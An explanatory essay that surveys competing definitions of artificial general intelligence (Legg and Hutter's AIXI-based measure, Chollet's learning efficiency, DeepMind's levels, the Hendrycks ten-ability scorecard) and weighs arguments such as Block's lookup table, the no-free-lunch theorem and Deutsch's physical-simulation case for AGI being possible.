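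The weights are meant to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will usually do better on this measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

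The formula doesn't depend on how π chooses its actions, so π could be a person pressing buttons. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward so far scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in nearly every environment.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. Apart from a scaling factor, Υ(π) is the reward that π can expect in an environment drawn at random according to the weights, when π isn't told which one it is. AIXI by definition maximizes this expected reward. Before each action, it considers every computable environment, weighs them by their simplicity and by how well they fit what it has seen, works out how each possible course of action would turn out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

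No computer can run AIXI. To find K(μ), a computer would have to show that no shorter program describes μ, and some shorter programs may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will finish. For the same reason, nobody can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that Υ is hard to turn into a practical test.

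None of this counts against AGI, because a system can be generally intelligent without being AIXI, as people are. AIXI isn't the best agent for every purpose either, since it starts out knowing nothing about our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want to ride in a car it was driving. A bigger problem with defining AGI by this formula is that it doesn't specify what score would qualify. Setting the threshold at "as general as a person" would require a human score, which Legg and Hutter admit they don't have. They suspect it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

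### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Switching machines changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. That hardly matters for many purposes, but here K is an exponent, so 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. Consider the first action of an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine, and an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some other reference machine has such a short program for this environment that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most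 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as desired.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what a natural one would be. One attempt to identify natural machines mathematically failed because the object meant to identify them doesn't exist. So the formula defines intelligence without specifying a mechanism, but somebody still has to decide which environments count most.

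### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can buy skill at any given task, either by building the solution into a system or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. What matters on his definition is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula for one task comes to

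efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of the system is an average of this over a range of tasks. Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system has before it starts. Experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is high when the practice says little about the situations the system will have to deal with.

Suppose two programs end up equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million. If they began with the same prior knowledge, the 50-hand program is much more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A third program that plays just as well because its programmer wrote in the winning strategy shows almost no intelligence by that standard.

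This definition still doesn't name a mechanism, but it does depend on a system's history, so two systems that behave identically today can get different scores, whereas Υ would give them the same one. This makes it harder to apply, because comparing people and machines fairly requires knowing what each of them started with. Chollet's answer, which led to the ARC-AGI tests, was to use puzzles that need only the basic knowledge he thought people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, mentions the worry that such a test may measure a knack for one class of puzzle.

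### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to defining AGI by performance. Their first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes, so it doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious to qualify. They also distinguish how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it performs at that standard, two things people often confuse.

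| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None of its own | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
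| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo share a cell in the grid because they played about equally well compared with people, although they work quite differently. Deep Blue searched through millions of positions a second and judged them with rules that its engineers had tuned. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned from human Go games and from playing against themselves.

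"Competent AGI" best fits what most people have meant by AGI. The placements in the last column are old and were always rough. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests should be like but did not supply one, so two people could put the same system on different levels.

### Definitions that build in a route

A definition of AGI can include a requirement about mechanism without anyone noticing. Mark Gubrud, usually credited with the first use of "artificial general intelligence", in 1997, described it partly as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". A much simpler machine that could do everything a person does would fail that condition. Defining AGI as an emulation of the human mind would likewise exclude a system that reasoned differently from people, however well it reasoned, much as defining "multiplication" as the method taught at school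 would exclude multiplying by halving and doubling.

Definitions of "agent" also differ in whether they say how the system is built. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". By Anthropic's definition, software without an LLM can't be an agent, whatever it can do.

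Whether the definition should require a body is a more difficult question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, as Lassiter and Bent summarise him, held that intelligence is situated in the world and develops through interaction with it. This is a serious hypothesis about what produces intelligence, and a machine that became generally intelligent without a body would count against it. If AGI had a body by definition, no machine without one could qualify, and the hypothesis could not be tested. But a definition can legitimately require a body indirectly, by including tasks that need one. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the well-known proposal that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Morris and colleagues left such tasks optional.

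Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that any system that leads to AGI must be able to change its own structure. A transformer given a problem that suits a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) "does not become a decision tree". That is true, but an LLM with tools can write a decision tree and run it, and GPT-6 Astra wrote several small solvers for one ARC-AGI-3 game. If this solves the problem equally well, it isn't clear why the transformer itself would need to change.

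### Block's table machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any definition based on behaviour alone. There are only finitely many typed conversations that last up to an hour, so programmers could in principle list all those in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. Whenever its partner types something, it looks up a conversation that began in exactly the same way and types the next line. It would talk as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

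The usual reply is that the machine couldn't exist. Say the partner has 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns. The list then needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block expected this reply and didn't accept it, because he was asking what intelligence is. For that purpose, a logically possible machine is a good enough counterexample, even if physics rules it out. I think the reply is sufficient for someone who only wants to classify machines that people might build.

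A machine of modest size that can cope with 10⁹⁰ conversations can't have stored them all, so it has to work out most of its answers. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber proposed in 2007 that a limit on storage would answer Block's objection to conversational tests. Chollet's definition excludes the table in a similar way, because the table counts as an enormous prior and the score drops to almost nothing. Both approaches limit what a machine may use without specifying how it must work.

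The objection that the table can't learn is less convincing. If you tell it your name at the start, it will use your name 20 minutes later, because the list contains separate conversations for people with different names. It can apparently pick up a new game in the same way. It stops learning only when the hour ends. So the objection works only if the test has no fixed end, or if learning means more than changed behaviour.

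Legg and Hutter accept the result. If an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter prove that a long enough table of AIXI's first moves can score as close to AIXI as you like on a version of Legg and Hutter's measure in which later rewards count for less and less. Judging an agent only by its results seems reasonable for an employer or a regulator, who needs to know what a system can do, but it is a strange position for somebody who thinks that "intelligent" describes more than results.

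Block's argument allows for intelligent machines, including neural networks, as long as they do more than look things up. LLMs can't be lookup tables in Block's sense, though some critics call them that. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and reads about 1,000 at a time, which allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ different inputs. Its 124 million parameters are far too few to store a response to each one. It may have memorised many passages, but it has to compute its response to nearly everything else.

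### General at which tasks?

People who agree to define AGI without saying how it is built still disagree about what it is. Aguilera Briones sorts current definitions into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and applies them to the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | What counts | Is the claim established? |
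|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Economic | Ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels | Position on a grid such as DeepMind's | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult across a whole battery of abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | No |

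A sixth position is that there is no single threshold, so it yields no verdict. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did the scoring alone, and says others still need to validate the method. Newer systems might also change some of the answers. Still, the comparison shows how two people can agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning unless one specifies a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. Majumdar proves that the distribution matters by considering an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. Leike and Hutter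 similarly choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI does badly. LeCun makes the same point less formally when he complains that human intelligence is specialised too.

This definition doesn't depend on how an agent works internally. If two agents behave identically within the budget, either both are AGI or neither is. The definition also limits memory, which excludes Block's table. But it requires that access to tools improve the agent's average score by some fixed amount. An agent that already did nearly everything perfectly without tools wouldn't have enough room to improve, so it couldn't be AGI, which is presumably a result nobody wants.

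Majumdar also overstates two conclusions. The first is that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop an agent from counting as AGI. The proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If an agent may fail on 5% of tasks, slightly more than 5% of the distribution has to move to a task it can't do. The second is that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". They are vague if they don't specify the tasks, but forecasters can specify them. According to Aguilera Briones, some already use the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025 as their criterion. People can still disagree about how good the work has to be and who checks it, but a forecast that uses this criterion is about particular tasks and has a meaning.

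## Must an AGI have a particular set of abilities?

One way to specify the tasks is to list people's mental abilities and test a system on each. The scores form a capability profile, which is evidence about whether the system is an AGI but isn't part of the definition. Under the working definition, an AGI can take up nearly any mental task that people can, and it might do so with a different mix of abilities from ours.

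Someone born blind can't recognise a face in a photograph, and someone with severe dyscalculia can't reliably do simple sums, yet nobody doubts that both have general intelligence. So neither sight nor arithmetic is necessary for it. But even if no single ability on the list is necessary, a system may still need some of them.

Henry Molaison is a harder case. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test. He could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. His IQ score did not reflect his memory loss, which would have prevented him from doing a job that required him to remember the previous week.

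### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known list of abilities for AGI. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues got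 their ten by leaving out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the ten counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
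| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
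| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area is divided into parts that are scored separately. Working memory, for instance, has two points for text, two for sound, four for images and video, and two for combining them. GPT-5 earned both points for text, none for sound, one for images and video, and one for combinations. It scored 4 out of 10 because it handles text as well as a person does and the rest badly, not because it has 40% of a person's working memory.

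A person doesn't need to score 100% to have general intelligence. A deaf person would lose all ten points for hearing and two more for remembering sounds. Few people with perfect senses would score 100% either, since the sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and one of the visual tasks is to generate a short video. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical graduate. A score of 100% might be enough to make a system an AGI, but it can't be necessary unless machines have to meet a higher standard than people.

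Borrowing a theory of human abilities also creates a difficulty. Psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ, so the theory would leave out any ability that everybody had to exactly the same degree, however essential it was. People who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others, which is why a fairly short IQ test can be informative. GPT-5 doesn't follow that pattern, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so a machine's success in one area is weaker evidence about its other abilities than a person's would be.

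The equal weights are a choice too. GPT-5 would score 32% if memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine areas shared the rest, and 63% if memory storage were left out. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with using a theory not designed with AI in mind, but points out that the weights, the way of combining scores and the treatment of memory are still up to whoever applies it.

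The totals are also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is for a model from August 2025.

### Two systems that both average 60%

Suppose system A scores 60% in each of the ten areas, while system B scores 100% in six and 0% in the other four. Which is closer to AGI depends on how one combines the scores.

| Method | Calculation | System A | System B |
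|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 60% | 0% |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 60% | 0% |
| Count | Number of areas at 100% | 0 | 6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, so A and B tie. The geometric mean and the minimum put A far ahead, and a simple count puts B ahead. An employer who needs proofs checked might sensibly prefer B, because B does six things as well as an educated adult and A does none that well.

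Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it hides serious gaps. He treats the different averages as members of one family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores, n is the number of scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati, who starts from a slightly different total of 58% for GPT-5, gets 16% with the geometric mean and 0% at p = −1. His own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

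The 16% depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and any product that includes zero is zero, so its geometric mean is strictly 0%. If it had scored 1% there, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, yet graders who award whole points, each worth 10% of an area, couldn't have distinguished that 1% from zero. Fourati also finds it reassuring that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on a hard puzzle test, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two such different scales to match.

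His objection to the arithmetic mean is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison fits some tasks better than others. Nobody can follow a film without remembering how it began, but being blind doesn't make someone worse at algebra.

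The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system is an AGI on this definition, because every average is 100% when all ten scores are 100%, and lower when any score is lower. It does affect how far a system appears to be from AGI, and whether it passes a lower threshold. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports a forecast that uses a lower threshold. In it, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident. A system scoring 100% in nine areas and 51% in memory storage would pass the 95% threshold, because its arithmetic mean is 95.1%, but it would fail if the geometric mean were used, which is about 93.5%.

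### Other lists

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and reading have no headings of their own. Speed is not on the list, but the researchers recommend measuring it separately.

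They would give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and report what share of the people a system beats on each faculty, without adding the scores up. Scoring above the median on all ten faculties would be a demanding standard. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. They aren't independent, so more people would, but still a minority. A standard that most people fail can't be a requirement for general intelligence, though it may be a useful goal for engineers.

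Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in one of the ten abilities will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They don't claim that these are the abilities every intelligence needs. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for machines, and that machines have cognitive processes that people lack.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long texts to read, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because the parts are getting harder to separate. They admit this is a bit like deciding a person has become more intelligent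 after picking up a calculator. The score of zero for memory storage depends partly on whether the test includes such tools. A model could often answer a question about yesterday's shopping list if a program saved notes on every conversation and showed it the relevant ones.

Marcus has since judged OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against a third list, ten criteria that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. Marcus thought it might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

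### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

LeCun rejects the idea behind these lists, that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

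Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he held that brains and today's AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program) and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

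LeCun and three co-authors made the argument at length a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They think it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then use people as the example of it. Magnus Carlsen, they say, is good at chess only by human standards. They add that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has limited time and memory, so it can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

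The last point is true, but it applies to every machine as well. Nearly all the rules that answer yes or no to a string of 100 zeros and ones have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list its answer for every string. That list would have about 10³⁰ answers, more than all the world's computers could store. If "general" meant able to learn any such rule, nothing could be general, and the word would be useless. Most people who talk about AGI mean something closer to the human range, as Hassabis said.

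His own claim about learning anything computable is too strong if he meant it literally. For any program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and always predicts the next digit, a second program can run the first and produce the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it runs. So no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. It is still true that a general-purpose machine could carry out any particular computable task if somebody supplied the right program or training, but that is a weaker claim.

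In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never end. Their proposal is close to Chollet's definition, though they don't want human performance as the benchmark. It is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, so a machine that met it would be an AGI in the ordinary sense. LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists is therefore no reason to think AGI impossible.

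### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides in this dispute mention the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. It concerns searching for good options. There is a finite set of options, and an unknown function f gives each option one of a finite set of values. An algorithm tries options one at a time without repeating any, and can use the values it has seen to choose what to try next. Let d be a list of values that it might find in its first m tries. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

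Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, in other words, every search algorithm does equally well on average.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. An algorithm opens two boxes to look for a 1. Each of the four possible results (00, 01, 10 and 11) comes from exactly two of the eight arrangements, whichever box the algorithm opens first and however it chooses the second. Three of those results contain a 1, so every algorithm succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. Wolpert had published a similar result for learning in 1996: if every rule is equally likely, a learner can infer nothing about unseen examples from the ones it has seen.

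Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no general-purpose method is best for every problem, and conclude that a definition of AGI covering anything computable isn't feasible. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares methods by giving every function equal weight, and nearly all of those functions have no pattern. The real world has many patterns. For example, objects keep their shape, the sun rises daily, and most words in a sentence depend on the others. A method that uses such patterns can outperform other methods on every problem people care about and still do no better than them when averaged over all functions. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

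The theorem supports a modest version of LeCun's view. Any system that learns well must have built-in assumptions about what the world is like, and it would learn badly in a world where they were false. Hassabis accepts this. But the theorem doesn't determine how many human tasks one set of assumptions can cover. One human brain can learn language, cooking and algebra, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does the same.

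Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that with a finite amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads itself over many. The success of specialised programs for protein folding gives this some support. But learning one task often helps with others. Someone who can read can learn about almost any subject without spending energy on learning to read again for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other, and add that unrelated ones can interfere. Finding the balance between these effects requires measuring real systems.

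### The argument that AGI is already here

If no single ability is necessary, LLMs may already qualify as AGI despite lacking some abilities. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued this in a comment in *Nature* early in 2026. They start from the common definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, human-like processing or superhuman ability.

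In an article for the university, Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

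Much of the comment answers objections. Philosophers quickly responded to it under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about the comment. Their responses are informal, and one critic, Will Conner, stresses that he is no expert, but several identify real weaknesses.

| Objection to LLMs | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Response on the blog |
|---|---|---|
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Daniel Story: the definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve movement |
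| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent | Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| They have no model of the world | A world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different | Ali Hasan: this ignores John Searle's argument that a program could answer correctly and understand nothing |
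| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Elisa Freschi: LLMs make different kinds of mistakes from people |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that children learn in another way |

The reply about chess masters is right that the two play equally well. But general intelligence is supposed to include learning unfamiliar tasks, and if both masters now had to learn Go, the one who learned chess in a year would probably do better. Whether slow learning counts against LLMs therefore depends on whether one is judging the skills they have or their ability to acquire more. Chollet disagreed with performance-based definitions on this issue.

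The Hawking example shows that movement isn't necessary, just as the example of blindness shows that sight isn't. But Chen and colleagues consider the objections one at a time, and there may be no person who, like some systems, lacks a body, lasting memory and goals of their own all at once.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raises the same objection about lookup tables as Block, but he also makes a better point about evidence. When a person answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer and that nobody told them what to say. That knowledge is part of why we infer intelligence, so it isn't mere prejudice to draw a weaker conclusion when a machine gives the same answer. The uneven profiles of ability support him. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 could solve the problems but not remember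 the conversation. We should therefore test machines more widely than people, but still count the results if a machine passes.

Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues assume people have general intelligence, setting aside LeCun's view that nobody does. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers a stricter standard, that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly hasn't met it. He describes current systems as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and doesn't much mind if somebody calls one an AGI.

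### What a gap shows

A gap in a system's profile is good evidence about that system. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which means that without outside help it couldn't get better at a job over several weeks as a new employee would. Anyone who thinks an AGI must be able to do this can reasonably conclude that GPT-5 was not one.

The cause of a gap is harder to identify from the score. Khoja and Hiscott discuss a visual IQ test made of patterns with a missing piece. Leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given the same puzzles as text, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, enough to beat most people. Their low scores on the images were therefore probably due to weak vision rather than weak reasoning.

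One LLM can also lack an ability that another has. GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored points in all of these except memory storage. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding invented facts, but Khoja and Hiscott report that Anthropic's Claude models, which are also LLMs, invented them far less often on a test of factual questions. The gap in memory storage, however, has a known cause that LLMs share: their parameters normally stay fixed after release. Khoja and Hiscott expect that closing it will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering should be enough to close the other gaps.

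They may be wrong about that. But someone who believes that LLMs can never close a particular gap needs a reason based on how LLMs compute or learn, because a low score only describes the model that took the test. A machine with a different design might not have the gap.

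## What is the case that AGI is possible in principle?

The simplest argument that a machine could be an AGI starts from human brains, which already have the general intelligence in question.

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their intelligence results entirely from physical processes, mostly in the brain.
3. Whatever exists is physically possible.
4. Therefore the laws of physics allow systems with general intelligence.

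This establishes physical possibility, the second step of the ladder. A mathematical definition such as AIXI establishes only the first step, because no computer can run AIXI.

Few people dispute premise 1 if "general" means the human range of abilities. Some reject premise 2 because they think a non-physical mind steers the brain. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for the claim this objection requires, that something non-physical affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy. He doesn't regard the question as entirely settled.

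The conclusion doesn't mention machines yet. Two more premises would bring them in:

5. If physics allows a system, it also allows somebody to build one like it.
6. A digital computer could reproduce whatever gives people general intelligence.

If we add premise 5, it follows that artificial general intelligence is possible, and if we add premise 6, it follows that a digital version is possible. Premise 5 is fairly safe if cost is no object, because atoms behave the same way whether an engineer or a growing embryo put them in place. But a laboratory-built brain made of living cells would satisfy premise 5, and most people who ask about AGI have computers in mind, so the answer to their question depends on premise 6.

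### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

People often support premise 6 with the Church-Turing thesis, which dates from 1936. Alan Turing imagined a machine that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if its tape starts with the other machine's description. The thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a universal machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure with pencil and paper.

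That claim is about procedures, and nobody has shown that a brain works by following a definite procedure, so it doesn't establish that a computer can imitate a brain. The argument also depends on a claim about physical systems. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Operating by finite means requires, roughly, that only a finite part of the computer changes at each step, according to a rule that somebody could write down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the simulation must produce each result with the same probability.

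The argument for a digital AGI then runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.
2. A human being is a finite physical system with general intelligence.
3. Anything that perfectly simulates a system with general intelligence has general intelligence too.
4. Therefore a universal computer can have general intelligence.

Premise 3 is true on any definition of intelligence that considers only what a system does. Someone who agrees with Block that his table machine isn't intelligent will reject the premise, because a big enough table would count as a perfect simulation of an hour's conversation.

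Premise 1 is a conjecture about physics, as Deutsch recognised. Logic doesn't rule out a physical device that could do something no Turing machine can, such as determine whether any given program will finish. If the laws of nature allowed such a device, and brains contained one, premise 1 would be false for Turing machines and an ordinary computer might be unable to do what brains do. Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would.

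His paper argues that the principle is consistent with known physics if the universal computer is a quantum computer, which the paper describes. The principle fails for a Turing machine in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously and so have more possible values than a Turing machine has possible inputs. This failure may not matter much for AGI, because people stay intelligent through fevers, coffee and the loss of some neurons, so a good approximation of a brain ought to be enough. An ordinary computer can also approximate a quantum computer to any accuracy, given enough time and memory.

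A simulation might need an impractical amount of time and memory. An exact description of *n* quantum particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating a brain may not require nearly that much detail, but Deutsch's principle doesn't limit how much time or memory a simulation can require. If the conjecture is true, the argument gets digital AGI to the second step but leaves open whether it is tractable.

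### "Creative Blocks"

Deutsch returned to the subject in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. In the version on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that the field of AGI has made "no progress whatever" in six decades, yet AGI "must be possible" because of a deep property of the laws of physics, the universality of computation. He says that those who thought AGI was impossible and those who thought it was imminent were both mistaken.

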